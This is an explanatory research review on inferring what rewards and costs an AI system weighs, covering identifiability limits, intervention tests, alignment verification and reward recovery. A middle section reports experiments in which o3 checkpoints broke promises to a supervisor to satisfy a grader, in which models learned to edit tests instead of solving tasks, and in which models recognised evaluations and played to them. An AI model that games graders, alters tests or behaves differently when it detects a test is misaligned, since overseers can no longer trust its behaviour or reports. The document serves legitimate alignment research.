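Assuming the wrong noise level does little harm, because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the ranking of policies. If the observer assumes a β of 1 and the real value is 0.5, the inferred rewards are half their true size. With the noisy choice rule, this is the only error that always preserves the full ranking. If the observer wants only the best policy, the rule still identifies it for any noisy system that takes the best actions most often. If the observer instead assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption can make the inference wrong.

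A wrong discount factor can be much worse, however small the error. Suppose a dispatcher with a true discount factor of 0.9 always takes the best action under reward A, and the observer assumes a factor of 0.89. One reward that fits the dispatcher's choices under that assumption adds 896 minutes for knocking the wall down, subtracts 110 for each day it lies in ruins and subtracts 1,008 for rebuilding it. At the true factor, a dispatcher with this reward would go round the wall, and would rebuild it if it were broken. So the observer could mistake a dispatcher that ignores walls for one that protects them.

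Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors in any environment where actions affect what comes next. A slightly wrong model of the dynamics has the same effect. These are worst cases, and an observer who prefers small numbers would probably choose reward A. But the observer would be assuming that preference rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give examples of more ordinary errors, all involving people. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking instead of that they wanted a drink. An observer who wrongly thinks an action was available will infer that the person deliberately avoided it.

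In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an inference program that models her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the program attributes the whole record to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns close to where it began. A program that allows for a human tendency to overweight the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An auditor could make the same mistake as the first program about an AI system that puts off a safety check, so tests of whether an objective includes later consequences have to distinguish impatience from a low value on the outcome.

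### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy, including the agent's errors and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with π, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function.

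Occam's razor seems a natural remedy: prefer the simplest pair, as measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But any pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because a short program can build each of them from π:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces π whatever the reward;
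- a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the lowest.

Every sensible pair of reward and planner also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the agent wants the reverse and always plans badly. For example, a dispatcher that wants to save time and plans well behaves the same way as one that wants to waste time but plans so badly that it always saves it. More data would not help, because the observer is already assumed to know π perfectly.

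Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and because people disagree about which choices are errors. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The results therefore apply only to languages in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code.

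The argument applies more strongly to some software than to others. Engineers who can read a route planner's search code know its planning algorithm, p, so they can reject the hypothesis that its objective is to waste time and it always fails. A language-model agent has no separate planner to read. If it deletes somebody's files, its behaviour alone may not show whether it gave the files no weight or gave them weight but planned badly.

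Researchers who replied mostly accept the result and add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No observation can supply these beliefs, but they argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about each other's motives. Skalse and Abate review attempts to build better models of the agent by including human attitudes to delay or risk. One group tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties. Another found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

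An observer can also use noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, including single steps and stretches in which nothing happens. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every step that can occur. Comparing a day with the wall in ruins to no day at all would distinguish rewards A and B, because the two options are worth the same under A, while the day in ruins is worth 2 minutes more under B. The result requires the comparisons to follow the noisy choice rule exactly and to come from the same reward as the system's actions. The second condition is far from certain when a language model answers questions about its preferences.

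### When one cost stands in for another

The same limits apply to finding an omitted cost, because behaviour reveals a cost's weight only where that weight could change the ranking of the available actions. If one of two plans saves more time and also disturbs the street less, the dispatcher picks it whatever the weight on disturbance. The choice depends on the weight only when the plan that saves more time also causes more disturbance. Even then, a single choice only narrows the range of possible weights, as on the two-plan morning.

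An honest estimate is therefore often a range. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of it and treat it as the true reward. The usual remedies are more data or stronger assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the answer whose worst possible error over the whole set is smallest, and reporting that error. On the two-plan morning, where the weight on disturbance lay between 0 and 0.5, this method gives an estimate of 0.25, with an error of at most 0.25.

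One term can also imitate another, as when children in the street slowed the vans and lost time looked like a weight on disturbance. Imagine a feed that chooses between selections of posts. A selection earns m minutes of use today and lowers the user's wellbeing by h units. Unhappy users leave, so each lost unit of wellbeing also costs ℓ minutes of future use. If the feed counts present and future use equally and gives wellbeing a weight of w, it ranks selections by

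m − (ℓ + w)·h

Suppose a feed's choices show that it gives up 2 minutes of use today to prevent one unit of harm. Its objective may count only use, if it predicts that each unit of harm will lose 2 minutes of later use because users leave (ℓ = 2, w = 0). Or it may predict that no users will leave and give wellbeing a weight of 2 (ℓ = 0, w = 2). Any other split that adds up to 2 fits the choices equally well. Measuring how many users leave would help tell these explanations apart only if the feed's predictions match the measurement.

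The difference matters when users cannot leave, for example because their employer requires them to use the product, which makes ℓ zero. A feed that protected wellbeing only to keep its users would then stop protecting it, while one that gave wellbeing a weight of 2 would continue. Researchers can create this contrast with a designed intervention, without waiting for a case where real users cannot leave.

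Fitting a model to ordinary records of behaviour may favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%. They consider the objection that finer details, such as how the person goes about the task, would reveal the goal. They reply that, in the history of language modelling, models that treated sentences as simple chains of words predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

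## Changing one thing at a time to find the reason for an action

In ordinary records, costs and benefits often rise and fall together, so several explanations can fit the same behaviour. An observer who controls the situation can separate these explanations with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one feature of the situation to see whether the system's behaviour changes. For example, a system that acts to bring about an outcome loses its reason to act once that outcome is certain to happen anyway, and a system that holds back to avoid a harm loses its reason to hold back once the harm will happen whatever it does.

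In the van formula, when each van causes 4 units of disturbance, a dispatcher with a weight of 0.5 sends 8 vans down the street, and one with no weight sends 10. Suppose a builder runs a drill beside the street all week, so loudly that nobody there notices a passing van. Once the first dispatcher has this information, it should send 10 vans, while the second should stay at 10. The first was therefore holding back two vans to keep the street quieter. A dispatcher with a fixed limit of 8 vans would still send 8, because its limit does not depend on what the residents hear.

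### A behavioural definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this logic to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would no longer want to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

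A harm can therefore be unintended whether or not the agent gave it any weight. Bob may have cared about the car but decided that the money mattered more, or he may not have cared at all. An observer could find out which by offering him smaller and smaller payments until he hesitates, and then telling him that Alice is about to scrap the car. If he now lights the fire, concern for the car was holding him back.

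Fixing one outcome at a time can miss reasons that work together. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 7 in total. If she would get one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If she would get any two regardless, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would stop. The definition therefore allows the observer to fix a set of outcomes together, but the set must be the smallest that changes the action. This excludes irrelevant effects, such as Alice being signed up to the charity's newsletter.

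So far the definition depends on what the agent values and believes, which an observer usually cannot see. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system adopts in environment M. Let M_Y be the same environment with the outcomes in the set Y fixed at the values they had under that policy. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y if

Γ(M_Y) ≠ Γ(M)

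and no smaller set would produce a change. The full definition can also fix an outcome in some circumstances and leave it free in others. The behavioural version agrees with the original one if the system chooses a best policy after every intervention, and chooses its policy over an alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

Researchers applied this method to the video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. When they placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of it. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

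Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead.

Another of their tests shows how applying the definition can lead to inferring an intention that may not exist. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named it in English, GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4 stopped translating once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had translated the text to give the user that knowledge. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have made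 it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. It would help to test a third prompt that names the explosive but says that the user does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that as well, the name would probably be the cause.

### Systems that cannot respond

An intervention is informative only if the system can respond to it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

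The system also needs information about the change. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone does not count as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Policies learned by trial and error are often similar, because they adapt during training and then stay fixed.

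Suppose the dispatcher is a fixed policy learned from last year's mornings, and a school opens on the residential street. If the policy receives no information about schools, it will send the same vans no matter how much weight its training reward gave to disturbance. The tester would have to retrain the policy or change an input it does receive. Language models are easier to test because they can adapt to new information in a prompt without retraining.

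Kenton and colleagues also describe how to tell whether a system values something for its own sake or only for what it leads to. Their example is a mouse on an icy floor, with cheese probably to its right. If the mouse learns that the ice will usually carry it in the opposite direction, it changes which way it sets off. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to changes in the ice. In general, the tester stops a quantity from affecting anything else, makes sure the system knows this, and checks whether the system still responds to changes in that quantity.

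This test can show why the feed gives up 2 minutes of use to prevent one unit of harm to its users. The tester makes clear to the feed that one group of users cannot leave. The amount of use the feed still gives up per unit of harm to that group measures its weight on wellbeing. If it now gives up half a minute, that weight is 0.5, and the other 1.5 minutes came from the expected loss of users.

The same reasoning shows a problem with one proposed safeguard for feeds, which was to score recommendations by the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of by real clicks. This was meant to ensure that the feed would gain nothing by shifting people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. A feed that adapts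 in this way to how it influences people meets the researchers' test for goal-directed influence, even though its score doesn't include opinions.

### A test of the dispatcher

A tester can now return to the month in which vans went down the residential street every morning. The software runs on simulated mornings with the original two plans. The bypass plan saves 40 minutes, and the street plan saves 46 minutes but sends 12 vans past the houses. The tester varies three things separately:

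- **The size of the cost.** Each van causes either 1 or 4 units of disturbance.
- **What the dispatcher knows.** The map either marks the street as residential and gives the disturbance, or leaves both out, in which case the dispatcher assumes there is none.
- **Whether a harmless route exists.** The bypass is either open or closed. When it is closed, the only alternative to the street is to leave the vans in the depot, which saves no minutes.

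The savings stay at 46 and 40 minutes throughout, so a dispatcher that avoids children only because they slow its vans has no reason to react when the disturbance rises.

The table shows what four dispatchers do. In the first column of results, every condition for a response is met: the disturbance is high, the map is complete and the bypass is open. Each later column changes one of these conditions.

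| Dispatcher | All in place | Disturbance cut to 1 | Map incomplete | Bypass closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on disturbance | Street | Street | Street | Street |
| Weight of 0.2 | Bypass | Street | Street | Street |
| Ban on residential streets | Bypass | Bypass | Street | Depot |
| Habit of using the bypass | Bypass | Bypass | Bypass | Street |

If the dispatcher takes the street with everything in place, the tester can reject the lack of a better route and the lack of information as explanations, because a better route was available and the map showed the disturbance. The dispatcher's weight on disturbance is then at most 0.125, which is the 6 extra minutes divided by 48 units of disturbance. If it still takes the street when each van causes 40 units, its weight is at most 0.0125.

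If the dispatcher takes the bypass when everything is in place and the street in the other three columns, it gives disturbance some weight, between 0.125 and 0.5. The month of vans then needs another explanation, and the tester could check conditions on the real street to see whether the disturbance was too small, the map was incomplete or the bypass was closed. A weight of 1 would produce the same four choices as the ban. The tester could tell them apart by cutting the disturbance to 0.1 units per van. The weighted dispatcher would then take the street, but the ban would still keep the vans out.

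The starting point affects what the tester can detect. Suppose that during the real month the disturbance was 1, the map was incomplete and the bypass was closed. A tester who began there and changed one thing at a time would see no response from a dispatcher with a weight of 0.2, because opening the bypass does nothing while the map is incomplete, and completing the map does nothing while the bypass is closed. The tester should either begin with everything in place and remove one thing at a time, or run all eight combinations.

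A larger disturbance also makes the test less vulnerable to noise. When the disturbance was 1, twelve mornings were too few to tell a noisy dispatcher with a weight of 0.2 from one with no weight. With the same noise and a disturbance of 4, the dispatcher with the weight takes the street on 14% of mornings, while the one without it still does so on 95%.

The results would be more reliable if the tester also checked whether the dispatcher uses the new map information at all. The tester can add a two-hour road closure to the same part of the map. If the dispatcher sends a vehicle into the closure, it is not reading that part, so its lack of response to the children is not evidence about its weights.

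The second check matters more if the dispatcher is a language model. A sentence about children playing in the street describes a harm, but the model may also take it as a hint that somebody wants it to avoid the street. The tester can use the same sentence about a street that neither plan uses. If the model becomes just as cautious about its own route, it is probably reacting to the hint.

A further change, removing the permission from the instructions, tests whether the dispatcher acted because it misread that permission. None of these changes shows whether the dispatcher behaves differently because it recognises a test.

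### Certifying agreement with a few questions

Sometimes an auditor needs to know only whether a system will make the choices that are best under a known reward function, not what the system's weights are. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) develop a "driver's test" for this purpose in *Value Alignment Verification*. They count a rational robot as exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's.

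Both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Each question offers the robot two courses of action, A and B. If it prefers B, the tester learns that

w′·(Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0

where w′ is the list of the robot's weights and Φ is the discounted total of each feature along a course of action. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line (or, with more features, a plane). The tester works out which of these inequalities together guarantee the right choice in every situation, drops those that follow from the others, and asks only the questions that remain.

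Suppose the delivery company wants its dispatcher to give up one minute to keep one van off the street. Only two kinds of morning occur, and on both the street plan sends 12 vans down the street. On the first kind, the street plan saves 6 minutes over the bypass, so the company wants the bypass. On the second, it saves 20, so the company wants the street. If the dispatcher makes the choice the company wants in both cases, its weight is between 0.5 and about 1.67 minutes per van. The company doesn't know the exact weight, but any weight in that range leads to the right choice on both kinds of morning.

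In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a simulated island to reach a green square worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each white square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to certify any robot that meets the assumptions. The first is whether it would rather reach the green square than visit more white squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

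Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under some reward function. This lets the tester use the robot's answers to predict what it will do in situations that the test did not include. They also assume that its reward function is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. If the dispatcher also gave weight to fuel, it could answer both questions correctly and still choose badly on a morning when the plans used different amounts of fuel.

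The certificate also doesn't cover costs that the reward function behind it leaves out. If the company's own reward function omits the drivers' rest, a dispatcher that exhausts its drivers can agree with that function perfectly.

Testers can certify exact agreement by asking about preferences, but not by observing actions alone, because a robot that is indifferent between two actions may choose the right one during the test and the wrong one the next day. The strict inequality above excludes such ties. For testers who can see only actions, the team tried three ways of choosing which situations to test. The most accurate, adapted from a method for teaching by example, was nearly perfect in simulated grids, but any test based only on actions can pass a robot that it should fail.

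The team also tested its method in a driving simulator, where the tester has to learn the person's reward function from their preferences. With simulated people, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot test with real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

If testers can design the environments and see the robot's whole policy in each, they need only two carefully built environments to check, within a chosen margin of error, whether a rational robot agrees with a known reward function across an infinite family of environments.

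All of these tests work only if the system's answers reflect its own reward function. A system that gives whatever answer it predicts the examiner will mark correct could pass and then behave differently.

### Training opposite beliefs into two copies of a model

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiments on the language model o3 to detect reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

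In the honesty experiment, the model needed a file-editing tool for a programming task. To get access rights for the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

The team finetuned (further trained) each of the two copies on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these are swapped. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership demands. They leave out how AI models behave, because the copies might otherwise imitate that behaviour.

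One authority favours honesty and the other favours finishing in both sets, so a model that gave the two equal influence should behave much the same in both copies. The table sets out the results for the two o3 checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
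| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader in both copies. A tester who saw only the second copy would wrongly conclude that the model gives honesty a large weight, since it kept its promise 91% of the time even though the leadership wanted the task finished. Only a comparison with the first copy would reveal the error. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

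The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because finetuning on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often. The team suspects that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more salient in general.

### Why both beliefs have to change

A simpler design that changed only the belief about the grader might not distinguish a model that serves its users from one that serves its grader. A model that learns that graders reward a certain style of code may infer that users want that style too, and adopt it for the users' sake. Both models would then change in the same way. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer.

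Early experiments used models trained to please a known authority. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. It then read documents about an invented EU regulation on coding style, which did not mention the leadership's view of the regulation. The model reasoned that the leadership must want compliance, and it adopted the style. Behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show which one a model had learned to please. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

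The revised method gave the right answer in most cases. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether each of three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b had learned to please graders, users or the leadership. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this mainly to weak training of that version, and notes that the original model already favoured the grader.

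Most of the o3 experiments used Python style choices where neither option is more correct, such as single or double quotation marks. For each of four checkpoints, the team trained 36 copies, covering every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each other authority grew during training, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints had therefore not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

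Models that had learned to cheat showed a stronger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The documents contained nothing about such cheating. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its gpt-oss-120b version had learned to seek reward faster and more openly.

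The growth across the o3 checkpoints could have other causes. Later checkpoints mention the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, so they might be better at remembering them. When the team kept only the responses that recalled those claims correctly, the gap still grew, although this filter discarded nearly all of the early checkpoint's responses on many tasks. Differences in reasoning length did not explain the growth either. Another possible cause is that graders are more closely associated with programming than leaders or users are. The team suggests checking this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but has not yet done so. The growth also appeared in tasks built around ethical conflicts, which makes this explanation less likely.

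### When a model recognises the test

Writing the two preferences into the prompt would take much less compute than finetuning dozens of copies. But the invented preferences are often implausible (in one, OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks), and a model may not treat them as true when they appear in a prompt. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and act as the evaluator seems to want.

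Højmark and colleagues also tested a less resource-intensive version, which puts the preferences in the prompt. It worked on models explicitly instructed to favour one authority, so the design itself was sound. It also detected reward-seeking in both the early and late o3 checkpoints, but it could not show which had more. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and the leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one, while the gap between the grader and users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one. With the preferences in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap in both comparisons. Five other prompt-based tests also did not consistently rank one checkpoint above the other.

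The team thinks the most likely cause is that the model recognised the test. The late checkpoint reasoned more about how it might be evaluated, and in a few transcripts a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and chose the other option. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes did this too. So a model that recognises a test can appear less reward-seeking because it is trying to please the evaluator.

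Without an instruction to consider each authority's preferences, the models often ignored them and just wrote the code. The instruction prevents this, but it probably makes the test easier to notice.

With finetuning, the prompt doesn't have to state the conflict. The model sees only an ordinary-looking task and has to recall what the grader rewards. The same method could help test for other omitted costs. To test a language-model dispatcher, for example, a team could train one copy to believe that vans greatly disturb a particular street and another to believe that they hardly disturb it, then give both the same unremarkable map. By the logic of belief transfer, the training documents would also have to give both copies the same account of what the company wants and what the grader rewards. Otherwise, the first copy might avoid the street only because it infers that somebody will penalise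 it for sending vans there.

### What the contrast cannot separate

The method does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its objectives. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both follow the grader while oversight is present. The two models could behave very differently once the grader has no power over them. The test from *Discovering Agents* suggests that one could separate them by also training each model to believe that the grader's scores affect nothing that happens later. A model that wanted approval only for its consequences should then stop following the grader.

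A small gap is also hard to interpret, because with a new model it could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the finetuning did not work. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and even then models sometimes failed to use beliefs they could state correctly when asked.

The finetuning may also have changed the copies in unintended ways, and the team did not compare them with the original models on a broad range of unrelated tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks.

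Future models might notice that somebody has altered their beliefs. The team scanned about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one in which a model considered that the information about graders might be a "red herring". The scan could detect only doubts that the models stated.

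## Estimating how much weight a system gives each cost

Changing one feature at a time can show that a cost affects a system's choices. To find out how much time, for example, the system gives up to avoid that cost, an observer has to convert the frequencies of its choices into weights. The noisy choice rule makes this possible because, with two options, it implies that the log-odds of taking the first (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's) equal β times the amount by which the first option's value exceeds the second's.

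Suppose the delivery dispatcher can replace a standard route with an alternative that saves 2 minutes and does no damage, and it takes the alternative 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Two minutes therefore add 1 to the log-odds, so each minute adds 0.5. Another alternative saves 10 minutes but does one unit of damage, such as a broken gatepost. The dispatcher takes this one 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 3. The 10 minutes alone would have added 5, so the damage must have taken away 2:

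0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3

The weight is the penalty for damage divided by the value of a minute, which is 2 / 0.5, or 4 minutes per unit of damage. A noisier dispatcher with the same priorities might have coefficients of 0.25 for a minute and 1 for damage, and its weight would still be 4.

With more comparisons, observers usually estimate all the coefficients at once by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, did this with language-model agents that represented a hospital's patients, physicians or operations staff. In each comparison, an agent chose between two arrangements for an emergency department, one with shorter waits and one that needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. The team showed each pair in both orders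 and fitted coefficients for waiting time, opening hours and a tendency to pick whichever option came first.

### When an estimate of zero means zero

An estimated weight needs a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose the dispatcher's percentages come from 100 simulated mornings with each alternative. The 95% interval for its weight on damage runs from about −1.3 to 6.4 minutes. The best estimate is 4 minutes, but the interval includes zero, so the observer can't rule out that the dispatcher ignores damage. With 1,000 mornings for each alternative, the interval narrows to 2.8 to 4.9 minutes, which excludes zero.

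An observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and call a cost omitted because the interval for its weight includes zero. An interval from −1.3 to 6.4 is also consistent with a weight of 6. Before calling a weight zero for practical purposes, the observer has to decide on the smallest weight that would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

The number of mornings the observer needs depends heavily on the choice of test plans. Suppose the smallest weight that matters is one minute, and the dispatcher's true weight is zero. The dispatcher takes the damaging alternative, which saves 10 minutes, more than 99% of the time, and such one-sided choices reveal little about the weight. The observer would need roughly 4,000 mornings with each alternative to bring the upper limit below one minute. If the damaging alternative saved only 2 minutes, like the harmless one, about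 100 mornings with each would be enough.

Boresta and colleagues calculated their intervals by generating 1,000 artificial sets of choices from the fitted model, estimating the weight again from each, and keeping the middle 95% of the estimates. They did not calculate a weight when the coefficients for both costs were almost zero, because the ratio of two such numbers could take any value. Their intervals assume that the fitted formula is correct, so they don't cover error from leaving out a feature the system responds to.

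### Leaving a feature out of the fit

Suppose the dispatcher gives no weight to damage but gives up 2 minutes to avoid each unit of noise, and each unit of damage comes with 1.5 units of noise. An observer who records only time and damage will estimate a weight of 3 on damage. In general, when noise rises in step with damage,

estimated weight on damage = true weight on damage + weight on noise × noise per unit of damage

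The error can also make a real weight look like zero. If damaging routes save fuel, and the dispatcher values the fuel saved per unit of damage at 4 minutes, that saving will cancel a true weight of 4 minutes per unit of damage. More data of the same kind only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate, so the observer has to record fuel use or vary it separately from damage.

A missing feature that is unrelated to damage causes less error. It acts as extra noise, which shrinks both coefficients by about the same factor and leaves their ratio roughly right.

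### The weights behind a ranking

PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme in Mexico, shows how large this error can be. It began in 1997 and paid cash to poor households, which it ranked by a poverty score. In a fit that uses only household characteristics, Indigenous households have 47% higher priority. The programme may have favoured them, or they may have had more to gain from the money. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) develops a method for separating these two reasons.

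In their model, the value of paying household *i* is

ΔSᵢ = μᵢ · (Δconsumptionᵢ + λ₁·Δschoolingᵢ + λ₂·Δhealthᵢ + C)

Each Δ is the effect of the payments on that household. The welfare weight μ depends on the household's income, size and indigenous status, and on the age and education of its head. The two λs give the value of children's school attendance and health relative to consumption, and C is the value of paying a household regardless of the effect.

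In the first step, the team estimated the effects. Officials had chosen at random which of 506 villages joined early, so the team could compare similar households with and without payments. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect differs between kinds of household. In the second step, they treated the ranking as a series of noisy choices, first of the top household from the full list, then of the next from those that remained, and so on. They looked for the weights that made the observed ranking of 6,642 households most probable. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated both steps on resampled households.

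When the fit includes the programme's effects, the sign reverses, and the ranking is consistent with a welfare weight on indigenous households that is 11.7% lower than on others. Their consumption rose so much more than other households' that a programme with equal weights would have ranked them even further ahead. For example, if one household gains twice as much as another but the ranking implies that helping it is only 1.5 times as valuable, its welfare weight is 0.75 times the other's.

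The estimated weights on schooling and health are both indistinguishable from zero, but this doesn't establish that the programme ignored either one. The interval for schooling includes values up to 36% of a person's daily consumption for each day at school, and the Mexican residents whom the team surveyed put the value at about 35%. So the ranking can't show whether the programme ignored schooling or valued it as much as those residents do. The interval for health is more informative because its upper limit is 2% of daily consumption for each sick day prevented, far below the residents' imprecise average of 34%.

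Björkegren and colleagues point out that their method assumes a value of zero for any outcome left out of the formula. The implied weights can also differ from the officials' own values if the officials were wrong about who would benefit, so an effect can appear to have been unimportant to them when they didn't know about it.

They also suggest a consistency test, which they did not run. If a government has several programmes, an analyst can estimate the welfare weights behind each and test whether the weights are the same across programmes. Different weights would mean that the programmes together don't maximise one weighted sum of people's welfare, at least given what the analyst now knows about their effects. An auditor could run the same test on a company's software by comparing, for example, the weight it gives damage when planning morning rounds with the weight it gives damage when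 planning evening ones.

### Recovering a reward from text

A language model's answer doesn't come with measurements of costs such as time and damage, so an observer first has to decide which features to measure. Three research groups collected responses to the same prompts from two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training on a known reward. They looked for a reward that scored the trained version's text higher, and could then compare it with the real one.

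In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then recovered a reward for each. They defined the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the base model's internal representation of a text. Their maximum-margin method adjusts the weights until non-toxic text outscores toxic text by a set amount, with a heavier penalty for errors that favour the toxic text. On sentences not used in the fit, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

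The team also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model is a weaker check because its probability fell only slightly under both rewards, from 23.7% to about 22%. The method also relied on information that an auditor wouldn't normally have, since the researchers sorted the text by toxicity and so specified which cost to look for.

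Fitting produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight classified text about equally well but scored it differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Behaviour alone cannot remove this ambiguity, and an auditor who reported only one of the eight would hide it.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) therefore estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They again use a weighted sum of internal features, and start with a broad bell curve centred on zero for each weight. For each pair of texts, the noisy choice rule gives the probability that the trained version's text has the higher reward. Bayes' rule then shifts the distribution towards weights that make the observed pairs likely. They add the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution produced by the previous round.

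For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the logarithm of a measure of the distribution's volume fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. Accuracy at telling which text in a pair came from the trained version hardly changed, going from 76.0% to 75.2%. The method's estimates had therefore become more certain but not more accurate. The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate the uncertainty when features overlap. On a second task, where the known reward measured helpfulness, accuracy was about 73%.

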